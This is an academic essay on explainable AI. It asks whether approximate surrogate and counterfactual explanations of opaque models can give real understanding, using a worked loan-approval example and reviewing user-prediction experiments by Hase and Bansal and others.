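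An idealization may misrepresent factors that make no difference, as the gas law does, or factors that make a difference, as the bat model does. The second kind is riskier because its users must already know which pattern they want to see and what accuracy they are giving up to see it.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong. If an explanation agreed with the model on every input, a lender could use the explanation instead of the model. If the lender still needs the model, the explanation must disagree with it on some inputs, and it is wrong about those.

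Rudin's argument poses a dilemma but does not prove that true explanations are impossible. For example, the two-line rule for the lender's model is simple and matches the network exactly. Rudin would advise the lender to replace the network with the rule, and she thinks such replacements are often available. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that three short rules about age and past crimes predict just as accurately. Fleisher answers that many developers do find opaque models more accurate for tasks such as translation and image recognition. Rudin's argument also applies best to explanations of a whole model. A statement about a single case can be exactly true, for example that an income of 48 would have got the applicant her loan.

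Rudin then argues that a method whose explanations are only usually right cannot be trusted. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether hers is wrong.

Rudin also objects that even a surrogate that agreed with the model every time might do so for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Even if a model does not use race, a surrogate that imitates it well could offer the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". She proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. I think this is her strongest point,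 because a perfectly accurate summary can still give the wrong reason, as in Pritchard's house fire.

### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher calls this family of complaints the rationalization objection. Boris Babic and colleagues, writing about medical AI, had claimed that explanations produced after the fact give only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher reconstructs the objection as follows:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the opaque model.
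2. The explanation is not perfectly faithful to the model.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

He accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because the ideal gas law and the bat model have both features and still give people considerable understanding. He also argues that LIME, which fits a simple linear formula around one prediction, has three benefits of a scientific idealization.

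The first is simplicity, since a person can work through a linear formula on paper. Fleisher concedes that a plain mistake can be simple too, so simplicity counts in LIME's favour only if its formula also predicts well.

He calls the second benefit flagging. The gas law sets the effect of molecular interactions to zero, which is so obviously false that a competent user takes it as a sign that interactions don't matter. LIME similarly greys out the parts of an image that made little difference. In one well-known case, it showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME's linear formula was a false description of how the classifier worked, but it still exposed the classifier's reliance on snow.

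The third benefit Fleisher identifies is focus, as in the bat model. LIME accounts only for small changes to the input, so it treats a feature as unimportant even if a large change to it would matter. He thinks this suits loan applicants, who would rather hear about a small rise in income than an enormous change in their debts.

The wolf example refutes the third premise as a general claim. I am less convinced by the comparison with flagging. A physicist knows that molecules interact, so she knows that the zero is deliberate. An applicant who sees a chart with no bar for debt cannot tell whether debt makes no difference, whether it would matter if it changed more, or whether the method has failed. A small change in her debt is not always safe either, because a debt of 21 would get her rejected and LIME can miss the debt limit altogether.

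Fleisher considers the related worry that nobody derives a LIME formula from a network the way physicists can derive the gas law from a fuller theory. He replies that Michael Strevens, whose account of flagging he uses, does not require such a derivation. He also admits that explanation methods often disagree, that people can manipulate them, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He claims only that nothing rules out successful uses in principle. Surrogates have one advantage over most scientific models, because an engineer can rerun the opaque model on any input, while biologists, for example, cannot rerun the evolution of bats.

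### When is an idealization legitimate?

If a false explanation can be a good idealization, we need a way to tell good idealizations from bad ones. Sullivan (2024) proposes one in *SIDEs*, short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations". She begins with an idealization that went wrong. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. It therefore overestimated the farms' share of the pollution and underestimated the roads' share, and the assumption was later dropped. The gas law is a good idealization even though it contains a falsehood, so falsehood alone cannot be what was wrong with the nitrogen model.

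Sullivan's framework has four stages, and an idealization has to pass each of them:

1. **Purpose.** The explanation has an aim that suits the setting, such as understanding a decision or helping someone reverse it.
2. **Idealization practice.** There is a recognised way of simplifying, and a reason to think it serves that aim.
3. **Ideals and rules.** The values behind the practice become a definite test, and the explanation passes it.
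4. **User-facing explanation.** The people who receive the explanation know what it is for and where it stops applying.

The stages must also fit together. A method might pass a strict mathematical test and still fail because the test was unrelated to what the method's users needed.

For the second stage, Sullivan tries Strevens's minimalist idealization, which lets an explanation distort only things that make no difference to the outcome. She then considers three rules that could test for this, where *b* is the opaque model and *e* is the explanation.

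- **Map:** *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every input *x*. The explanation and the model always give the same output.
- **Elimination:** *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*), where *X* is the full set of features and *Y* is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing those features leaves the decision unchanged.
- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold *t*.

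LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the opaque model, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly. But other researchers had hidden a model's most important feature from both methods, which suggests that they would not reliably pass such a test.

Sullivan argues that counterfactual explanations can also mislead, although they seem safer because they come straight from the model. Someone still has to choose which of many true ones to give. If gender was the main reason the model refused a loan, advice about paying off debt might be correct and useful, but it would hide that reason. Sullivan accepts such advice as long as the lender presents it as advice, not as an explanation of why the model refused. Good advice also has to be right about the world, not just the model,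 since an applicant who raises her income may change her debts in the process.

Sullivan concludes that current methods often fail as idealizations, on the working assumption that they aim at the minimalist kind. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Fleisher's comparison with the bats relies on leaving out things that make a difference, which the minimalist rule forbids. Sullivan allows that another practice might suit XAI better. One candidate is to use several imperfect models together, as chemists do with two incompatible theories of the chemical bond. An attack designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, so using both may offer some protection. But someone then has to decide what to do when they disagree, and several explanations at once may confuse an ordinary user.

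### A surrogate that is right 96% of the time

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender, and 900 of them have debts of 20 or less. The model rejects the other 100, whatever their incomes.

| Applicants | Number | Model | Surrogate | Decisions that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt up to 20 | 900 | Approves if income minus debt is at least 30 | Same | 900 |
| Debt above 20, income minus debt at least 30 | 40 | Refuses | Approves | 0 |
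| Debt above 20, income minus debt below 30 | 60 | Refuses | Refuses | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 960 |

The surrogate agrees with the model in 960 of 1,000 cases, or 96%, well above the best figure in the comparison Sullivan cites. But all 40 errors concern people with heavy debts, for whom the surrogate agrees with the model only 60% of the time.

Even the 60% figure overstates the surrogate's success. Suppose an applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 25. The model and the surrogate both refuse her, so her case counts as a success. According to the surrogate, she would get the loan with an income of 55. In fact, no income would be enough while her debt stays above 20. Like the man who blames vandals, she has the wrong reason for something that did happen. The surrogate is wrong about the effect of income for all 100 of these applicants, not just for 40.

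Sullivan's rules give different results here. Map detects the problem, but elimination does not, because it only checks the features that an explanation drops. The surrogate drops neither income nor debt, and its error is that it uses income even where income no longer matters. With a 90% threshold, the surrogate passes the probabilistic version of map for an applicant drawn at random from the 1,000 but fails it for one drawn from the heavily indebted, so a single accuracy figure means little unless we know which applicants it covers.

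How much harm the falsehood does depends on the use:

- The applicant with income 45 and debt 18 can use the surrogate to understand her refusal. It is exactly right for her, as long as her debts do not rise above 20.
- A branch that uses it to tell people whether to bother applying will encourage 40 people who have no chance. They lose some time, and perhaps a fee.
- A manager who uses it to forecast lending will expect 40 loans too many. The errors all go the same way, so they do not cancel out.
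- A regulator who wants to know how the lender treats people in heavy debt will learn something false about exactly those people.
- A heavily indebted applicant who asks why she was refused will get the wrong reason, and may spend a year trying to raise her income.

Fleisher would agree that the falsehood in the last case is unacceptable, because he holds that when a lender owes someone a justification for a decision, the reasons it gives have to be true. He defends idealization as a way to understand how a model behaves, not as a way to justify decisions to customers.

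*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) formalizes this dependence on purpose by measuring how much an explanation could improve a particular decision beyond what people manage without it. Its reanalysis of two earlier studies found that explanations helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews, but added little to what people could already do when judging whether a text was positive or negative. By this measure, the lender's surrogate could greatly improve the branch's decisions but make the regulator's worse.

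### Does it help to state the limits?

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that false explanations can be legitimate if people are open about where the explanations fail. On this view, which the paper calls bounded factivity, an explanation needs to be true only within limits that its users acknowledge.

Oh focuses mainly on science. His example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreatic tissue and used explanation methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The explanations suggested that clusters of hormone-producing cells lie closer to fat cells in patients with the disease. The researchers then measured the distances and found a statistically significant association after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. This is a good use of an imperfect explanation, but the result was confirmed by the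 measurements. The explanation helped the researchers decide what to measure, which a lucky guess could also have done. This fits the reading of Elgin on which falsehoods are useful instruments.

Oh also answers Rudin directly, arguing that a simple, readable model is itself only an approximation of the world, so anyone who accepts one has no reason to reject an explanation for only approximating a model. This works fairly well for diabetes, where the readable model and the explanation are both meant to describe the same tissue, but not for the lender. If the lender made its decisions with a readable rule, that rule would be the exact reason it refused someone, however badly the rule described borrowers in general. An approximate explanation of an opaque model doesn't give the exact reason.

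Still, stating the surrogate's limits helps a great deal. "For debts up to 20, the lender approves when income minus debt is at least 30" is true, so even a strict factivist can accept it, and it is as useful to the 900 people it covers as the unqualified rule. It helps because it specifies where the surrogate holds. "This explanation is right 96% of the time" is also true, but an applicant can't tell from it whether she is in the other 4%, which was Rudin's complaint.

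The repair is easy here because the errors are all in one place. Suppose another surrogate is also right 96% of the time, but its 40 errors are scattered among all 1,000 applicants with no describable pattern. It might be fairer, since the mistakes don't all fall on one group, but nobody could state its limits without listing the exceptions, and for a large network that list could become as unreadable as the network. Oh cites proofs that finding explanations that are both readable and exactly faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. He also admits that he has no measure of how tight the bounds on an explanation need to be. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the same trade-off for users, who may get a faithful explanation they can't use or a friendly one only loosely connected to what the model did.

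Somebody also has to find the limit and be willing to publish it. A lender that knows the limit may prefer to leave it out, because that makes its policy look more lenient. Applicants also have to read the limit and understand it. Physicists learn where the gas law fails as part of their training, but a loan applicant may read the rule and skip the condition that precedes it.

Even when all this goes well, the 100 people with heavy debts get no explanation. That is better than giving them a false one, but they are the people who fare worst under the model. The lender could give them a second rule, which would also be true: "for debts above 20, the answer is no, whatever your income." The two rules together make up the lender's whole model, so Rudin would ask why the lender still needs the network.

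## Does being able to answer what-if questions amount to understanding?

Grimm described grasping as the ability to anticipate how a change in one part of a system would change the others. Several philosophers hold that understanding consists of such abilities. On their view, the refused applicant understands the lender's model to the extent that she can work out what it would do given different incomes and debts. A true account of the model is of little use to someone who can't apply it. The view also suits XAI because researchers can ask people what-if questions and check their answers against the model.

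### Woodward's what-if questions

James Woodward holds that an explanation answers a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, quotes Woodward's definition and adapts it to opaque models. To explain an outcome, one needs a generalization that relates changes in the cause to changes in the outcome, and a statement of what the cause actually was. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalization must yield the actual outcome and correctly predict a different outcome for at least one other value of the cause.

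In Buijsman's version, *b* is the opaque model, *G* is the generalization and *ε* is the error one is willing to accept:

- *G*(*x*₁) = *b*(*x*₁) ± *ε* for the actual input *x*₁;
- *G*(*x*₂) = *b*(*x*₂) ± *ε* for at least one other input *x*₂, where *b*(*x*₂) differs from *b*(*x*₁).

The generalization "the lender approves when income minus debt is at least 30" correctly predicts a refusal for the applicant's actual income of 45 and debt of 18, and an approval for an income of 48 and the same debt. These two correct predictions are enough for a minimal explanation, even though the generalization fails for debts above 20. Buijsman treats such failures as a lack of depth. One explanation is deeper than another if it is more accurate, covers more cases or uses more abstract variables.

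Woodward's what-if questions concern interventions, which change one cause of an outcome and leave its other causes as they were. This explains why some correct calculations are not explanations. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. But changing the shadow would not change the pole, so the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Buijsman adds that if a program calculates the heights of poles from their shadows, the shadow does explain the program's output. An explanation of a model explains its output in terms of its input, even if causation in the world runs the other way.

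### From explaining to understanding

*External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (Kuorikoski and Ylikoski 2015) builds a theory of understanding on this account of explanation. It argues that understanding a phenomenon is being able to make correct what-if inferences about it, including inferences about how to bring about a change one wants. The more of these inferences a person can make, and the more precise they are, the more she understands. An applicant understands her refusal a little if she can say only that a much higher income would have helped. She understands it better if she can put the income threshold at 48, and better still if she knows that no income would help once her debt passed 20.

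Kuorikoski and Ylikoski deny that understanding is a special state of mind. People judge whether someone understands something by whether that person draws the right conclusions. A good mental model may be necessary for drawing them, but people judge the model by the conclusions too. This lets Kuorikoski and Ylikoski separate understanding from the feeling of understanding, which they consider a very unreliable guide to whether someone understands.

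Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's measure requires someone to decide which what-if questions matter before counting the correct answers. One could ask endless questions about the lender, and a person could collect thousands of correct answers about applicants who have no debts. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski accept that some gains in understanding are worth more than others, and they recommend concentrating on what matters in theory or in practice.

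Páez raises a different difficulty, that many statements about what would have happened are impossible to check. This is a serious problem for claims about history or the climate, but much less serious for claims about a trained model, because an engineer can enter an income of 48 and see what the model outputs.

The philosopher Alison Hills proposes a longer list of abilities for understanding-why, which Morita (2024) quotes in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. Applied to the applicant, whose income of 45 exceeds her debt of 18 by less than the required 30, the list is roughly this:

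1. She can follow someone else's explanation of the refusal.
2. She can explain it in her own words.
3. From the reason, she can conclude that the lender would refuse her.
4. From a similar reason, she can draw the matching conclusion. For example, someone with income 50 and debt 19 would get the loan.
5. From the refusal, she can work back to the reason.
6. From a similar decision, she can work back to the reason for that one.

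The last two abilities involve working out the reason from the outcome, so a test of predictions alone would not measure them. Suppose a neighbour with an income of 60 and a debt of 25 tells the applicant that the lender has refused him. If she knows only "income minus debt", she cannot explain the refusal, because under that rule he should have got the loan.

De Regt thinks that understanding requires an intelligible theory. As Stuart (2025) explains in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, de Regt counts a theory as intelligible to a scientist only if that scientist has the skills to build models with it. De Regt and three co-authors have since proposed a benchmark that would grade people and AI systems in the same way, partly by how wide a range of relevant what-if inferences they get right.

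### Testing whether an explanation has worked

Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, uses what-if questions to judge explanations of AI. Kim thinks a good explanation has to suit its audience, but sees a danger in leaving it at that. If the aim were only to make oncologists trust a diagnostic system, hypnotizing them would count as a good explanation. The grasp-ability test therefore counts an explanation as good to the extent that its audience understands "*x* because *y*", and sets three conditions for that:

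- **Counterfactual condition:** the audience can answer relevant what-if questions.
- **Moderate truth condition:** the explanation is reasonably accurate about how the model works.
- **No-luck condition:** the audience does not get the answers right by luck.

Kim imagines a bank whose AI system recommends mortgages. A black applicant complains of discrimination, so the bank submits ten equally good fake applications. The system accepts all five from white applicants but only two of the five from black applicants. The bank finds that the system has linked African American names to postal areas with high poverty, and poverty to failure to repay, and it offers this to the applicant as an explanation. To test the explanation, someone asks the applicant what would have happened if their name had sounded more like a white person's. The explanation is good only if the applicant can confidently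 answer that approval would have been more likely.

A person who guesses between two possible answers will be right half the time, so Kim suggests varying the question or asking several. Someone guessing at five such questions has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. Kim also suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each field.

Writing what-if questions is harder than Kim's examples suggest. In another example, a system classifies the bird in a photograph as a cardinal, which is red, and rejects the scarlet tanager because that species has black wings. Kim asks what would happen if the bird had black wings, and accepts only the answer that it would be less likely to be a cardinal. But another option, that it would be more likely to be a scarlet tanager, also follows from the explanation.

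The no-luck condition rules out random guessing, but it can fail to rule out a person who consistently applies a wrong rule. Someone who relies on "income minus debt" will correctly answer any number of questions about debts of 20 or less, and some about larger debts too. To find her mistake, the tester has to ask about someone like the neighbour, who has a large debt and a high income. A tester who knows about the limit of 20 can do this easily, but with a large network, perhaps nobody knows where such limits are.

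### More than prediction

Kim's test treats understanding as one thing with a score. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue that people need different abilities for different purposes. They want an account of understanding that makes sense across the disciplines involved in XAI, covers many kinds of case, allows measurement, and shows how understanding helps to secure things like fairness. They propose six groups of abilities, and illustrate them with a system that ranks job applicants. The lender's model would serve as well:

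| Ability | What it involves | With the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Knowing what an output means | Seeing that 27 is a score, and that it falls short of 30 |
| Assessing | Judging whether an output or process is acceptable | Questioning a rule that ignores income above a certain debt |
| Predicting | Anticipating the output for a given input | Expecting a refusal at income 60 and debt 25 |
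| Intervening | Finding a change that produces a chosen result | Seeing that 3 thousand less debt would bring approval |
| Explaining | Describing causes, or parts and how they interact | Telling an applicant which half of the rule applied to her |
| Designing | Specifying the parts and how they work together | Writing a scoring rule that meets the lender's requirements |

Abilities further down the table tend to be more demanding, though Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. Predicting means working out the output from an input, and a person may learn to do it just by watching many decisions. Intervening means working out which changes would produce a given result. Designing requires knowing how the parts produce the result, so training a deep neural network does not count as designing it. The lender's engineers could have built the network and still lack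 this ability.

Speith and colleagues do not think every explanation should aim for the most demanding ability. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess the decision, which she may be able to do without predicting any others.

Stuart thinks ability is too weak a requirement for understanding. People with good eyesight can see details that others miss, but this does not make them understand more. A radiologist who has learned to find tumours in X-rays does understand something, because she built a skill through practice and has some control over how she uses it. On Stuart's account, people have pragmatic understanding of a system if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for their goals, and deserve credit for gaining those skills. Stuart argues that explanatory and objectual understanding sometimes depend on pragmatic understanding.

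On this account, people who can use something well understand it even if they can't yet describe how they use it. Stuart cites a four-year study of ecologists, who often developed skills before anyone had spelled out the corresponding methods. An experienced loan officer might likewise predict the model's decisions without being able to state its rule.

It is harder to see why credit should matter to XAI. Suppose two officers predict and explain the lender's decisions equally well, but one studied for months and the other learned immediately. Stuart allows that very easy tasks may give people a "deviant" understanding that deserves no praise. But an applicant would have no reason to prefer the officer who had worked harder, and both officers would score the same on a test of their abilities.

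### A course that costs money

Suppose the applicant learns that the lender goes by income minus debt. She correctly works out that, with her debt of 18, an income of 48 would have got her the loan. She then borrows 6 thousand for a training course, which raises her income to 55 and her debt to 24. She expects to score 31 and be approved, but the model gives her a score of 10.

The missing debt limit is one source of error. She could also make an error by considering her income but forgetting how the course would affect her debt. The table gives the prediction she would make in each case.

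| What she knows about the model | She forgets the course loan | She counts the course loan |
|---|---|---|
| Income minus debt | 55 − 18 = 37, approval | 55 − 24 = 31, approval |
| The whole rule | 55 − 18 = 37, approval | Debt above 20, so 10, refusal |

Only the prediction at the bottom right is correct. Even with perfect knowledge of the model, she would predict wrongly if she imagined a higher income and changed nothing else.

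A pay rise would be an intervention on her income in Woodward's sense, but taking the course would not, because it also changes her debt, which affects the score separately. The counterfactual explanation that an income of 48 would have got her the loan describes what a pay rise would do, and she may mistake it for a description of what the course would do.

Páez objects that many counterfactual methods make this mistake likely by treating a model's inputs as causally independent. He cites Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera, who study how people can get unfavourable decisions reversed and argue that advice on doing so must account for real-world causal relationships. He also cites Sander Beckers, who points out that one needs to know which factors nobody can change.

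The debt limit is not even needed for the advice to fail. Suppose she can take a shorter course at the same rate, so that each extra thousand of income costs 0.6 thousand in new debt. While her debt stays at 20 or below, her score is:

income − debt = 27 + 0.4 × (income − 45)

At an income of 48, her debt would be 19.8 and her score 28.2, so the lender would still refuse her. Her score peaks at about 28.3, when her debt reaches 20, and the score then drops to 10. No course at this price would get her the loan, although an income of 48 would be enough if her debt stayed at 18.

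Changing one input at a time is still useful to an engineer who wants to know how the model uses income. The engineer should hold debt fixed, because the model treats income and debt as separate numbers however the applicant came by them. But the result should not be read as advice to the applicant. Good advice needs a causal model of her circumstances, and Páez reports that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera admit that such models are rarely available. The applicant may, however, know more about her own circumstances than the lender does. If the lender gives her the whole rule, she can put in the cost of the course herself, which she can't do with only a statement about an income of 48.

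### One example or a rule

Buijsman argues that a single counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalization. Suppose someone throws a baseball through a window, and we hear that the window would have survived a slower ball. This seems to explain the breakage because we infer that glass breaks above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, since the ball would have fallen to the ground first. Without a law of gravity to connect the Earth's mass to the ball's fall, that counterfactual explains very little.

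People can also infer the wrong rule. The applicant knows that the lender refused her at income 45 and debt 18, and would have approved her at income 48 and the same debt. Both facts fit the lender's rule, "income minus debt must be at least 30". They also fit "income must be at least 48", which wrongly predicts a refusal at income 45 and debt 15, and "income must be at least two and two-thirds times debt", which wrongly predicts an approval at income 38 and debt 12.

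Choosing a counterfactual that is close to the actual case does not solve the problem. Buijsman describes an image classifier that labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified it correctly when the shovel was changed to red or blue. This counterfactual is very close to the actual case, but it is puzzling until one supposes that the classifier takes mostly yellow pictures for bananas. Páez points out that there is also no neutral measure of closeness. For example, if borrowers' incomes vary more than their debts, a method that scales each change by the usual spread will count a 3,000 increase in income as a smaller change than a 3,000 decrease in debt. Páez adds that, with some methods, tiny changes to an input can produce completely different explanations.

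He also complains that counterfactual methods show people how to change an output but not why it changes. Baron (2023) describes a related criticism in *Explainable AI and causal understanding*. Chou and colleagues concluded in a review that counterfactual explanations do not clearly give people causal understanding, and traced the problem to the framework in which researchers had developed these explanations.

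Woodward's account suggests a partial reply to Páez. If a person knows how the score would respond to a wide range of incomes and debts, there seems to be little more to know about why the model refused her, except how its weights produce that pattern. So Páez's complaint applies to isolated counterfactuals but not to a rule that generates many of them. Páez largely agrees, since he recommends surrogates such as decision trees, where a user can follow another branch to see what would have happened. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed the best-known counterfactual method, could reply instead that they want explanations to help people act rather than "merely understand". But the course shows that people who want to act may need a rule as well.

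### The memorized table

If understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions, a person could apparently acquire it by memorizing the answers. Suppose incomes run from 1 to 200 thousand and debts from 1 to 100 thousand, all in whole thousands. A table with 20,000 rows would list the lender's decision in every case. Someone who had memorized the table would answer what-if questions better than almost anyone who had studied the rule, but might never have noticed the limit at 20.

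Kuorikoski and Ylikoski expect this objection and say that understanding requires putting knowledge to use, not just memorizing true statements. But the memorizer uses the table to answer questions. To exclude her, they could require her to infer her answers instead of recalling them. Understanding would then depend on how she arrives at an answer, although they had hoped to judge it by performance alone.

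A better reply is to require more than predictions. Speith and colleagues say that someone who parrots an explanation is not really explaining, and that researchers can detect this by asking people to reformulate the explanation. The table also contains no reasons, so the memorizer would struggle with Hills's fifth and sixth abilities. If she studied the rows until she could give reasons, she would have found the rule.

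Buijsman gives a reason why the table is a poor explanation even though it is completely accurate. His example is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. "It pecked because the object was scarlet" is true, but "because the object was red" is better, since it also covers crimson objects. Each row of the table is too specific in the same way, because it covers one combination of income and debt, while "debt above 20" covers thousands. An explanation can also be too abstract. "The pigeon pecked because something stimulated it" is more abstract than either but explains less, if the stimulus could also be food or an electrical signal to the brain.

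For most models, nobody could memorize the full table of inputs and outputs. The table for a model with only 30 yes-or-no inputs would have more than a billion rows. A person who does well on a large and varied set of new questions about such a model has almost certainly found some pattern in it.

A more realistic case is a loan officer who can answer any what-if question by typing figures into the lender's model, without having learned anything about how it produces its results. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski cannot deny that she understands the model just because she uses a computer, since they think scientists understand many things with the help of external tools. But using a tool to reason about a system is different from running the system itself. A chemist who heats a gas whenever someone asks what heating would do is running experiments, and we would not say on that basis that she understood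 the gas. The officer is doing the same with the model. A fair test would let her use a calculator or a written rule, but not the model.

### Knowing the cause and having the skill

Some what-if questions are so easy that being able to answer them does not distinguish understanding from knowledge. Morita discusses an argument by the philosopher Hu about a child who says her toy car is moving because she pushed it. If she has no idea what would have happened had she not pushed it, she does not know that the push was the cause. So anyone who knows the cause of something can answer at least one what-if question about it.

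This creates a problem for one of Kim's own examples, in which a climate scientist's young son can name the cause of global warming but, like the man in Páez's greenhouse example, can say nothing more about it. Kim suggests asking him what would have happened if greenhouse gases had not increased, and tentatively counts the right answer as a sign that he grasps the explanation. By Hu's argument, the boy could give that answer just by knowing the cause. Similarly, a loan applicant who is told that her income was too low for her debt can say that a much higher income would have helped. But to say whether an income of 47 would have been enough, she needs to know how the lender weighs income against debt.

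Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, accepts that abilities are part of understanding-why, and takes Hills's list as her starting point. But she argues that they are the same kind of ability as those involved in ordinary knowledge, and differ from practical know-how. A detective who can tell reliable witnesses from unreliable ones uses judgment to arrive at knowledge, and Sullivan thinks that drawing a conclusion from a reason takes the same sort of judgment. A potter's skill in centring clay on a wheel is different because it involves handling things. Someone can understand why the clay has to be centred without being able to centre it.

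Morita replies that Sullivan confuses the abilities people use to gain knowledge with the abilities they have once they understand. Suppose Alice reads in a good chemistry textbook that an ammonia molecule's pyramid shape makes it polar, meaning that its electric charge is unevenly spread. She used good judgment in trusting the book, and now she knows why ammonia is polar. But she may be unable to work out from the bent shape of a water molecule that water is polar too. If she could, Morita would say that she understood. In *EMU and inference*, Newman (2013) goes further and argues that scientific understanding requires a good deal of knowledge that does not consist of propositions.

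Morita's example shows that trusting a good source does not give someone the ability to handle new cases. But Alice might gain that ability by learning more facts about how shape affects charge, so the example does not show that the ability is more than knowledge. Likewise, the applicant could handle new cases once she knew both halves of the lender's rule and could subtract. She would then give the same answers whether her understanding was a skill or just more knowledge, so a test could not settle which it was.

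Sullivan's potter example affects how researchers should write their tests. An applicant may see that paying off 3,000 of debt would get her the loan but not have the money. She still has understanding, even though she can't change the result. When researchers test people on interventions, they should therefore ask which change would work, not whether the person can make it.

People can also understand something without being able to put it into words. Speith and colleagues grant this, along with the related objection that abilities may result from understanding rather than constitute it. They reply that they are offering XAI a useful way to specify and measure understanding, not a definition of it. They add that some situations require the outward ability anyway. A loan officer who understands a refusal perfectly but cannot explain it will leave the applicant no better informed.

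## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

In most experiments so far, explanations have made people slightly better at predicting a model's outputs or have made no detectable difference. People have done best with simple models that they could read themselves. The gains are larger when an AI system replaces the human reader, but they are weak evidence of what people learn.

The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described the two standard tests in 2017. In forward simulation, which *CoAX* (2026) uses to test people's understanding, a person sees an input, with or without an explanation, and predicts the model's output. For example, if she sees an applicant to the lender with income 52 and debt 19, the correct prediction is approval. In counterfactual simulation, she also sees the model's output for that applicant and predicts what it would be after a change,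 such as a rise in debt to 23. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally wanted people to find a change that would produce a different output, which tests what Speith and colleagues call intervening. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still runs the test that way, but most researchers now choose the change themselves and ask people to predict the result.

A high score on either test means little without a comparison, because people can often guess the model's output without an explanation. For example, anyone who reads a review calling a film dull and lifeless will expect a decent classifier to label it negative.

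### Early experiments, 2018 to 2021

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports the first experiments designed to isolate the effect of explanations on how well people predict a model's outputs. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted a network's outputs, saw explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. In the forward test, the network was wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. The explanations in this test covered different examples from the ones students had to predict, because a LIME explanation includes the model's output and would have given the answer away.

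Hase and Bansal compared five methods. Besides LIME, they tested Anchor, which gives a condition under which the model almost always produces the same output, and a prototype method, which shows the most similar known case. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips. The fifth method combined the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy after students saw the explanations, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

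| Method | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Before seeing explanations, the students predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on the reviews and 71% on the income records. Only LIME on income records produced a clear improvement. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same answers by type of test, prototypes also improved counterfactual predictions, by 9.5 points. These were the only two significant results in twenty comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error are so wide that several of the other methods could have helped by a few points without producing a significant result.

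One test item shows how an explanation can fail. The network had classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. The researchers then replaced that word and two others, and asked students to predict the new output. Anchor's condition didn't help, because it covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet". Woodward would say that it failed to cover any other value of the cause. The network classed the edited review as negative, and only 7 of 13 responses across all the methods were correct. No reviewer would write the edited sentence ("vibrant with devoid events"), so the test also partly measured how students expected a network to handle nonsense.

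Saliency maps did little better. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people online whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. Before answering, everyone saw 12 similar photographs and how the network had classified them, and half also saw saliency maps for those 12. People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1% (*p* = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer over 14 photographs. Random guessing would get 50%. The maps helped people notice particular features that the network responded to, such as parts of the animal's outline, but this hardly helped them with new photographs. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which highlighted image regions did not help people predict the behaviour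 of a model that answers questions about pictures.

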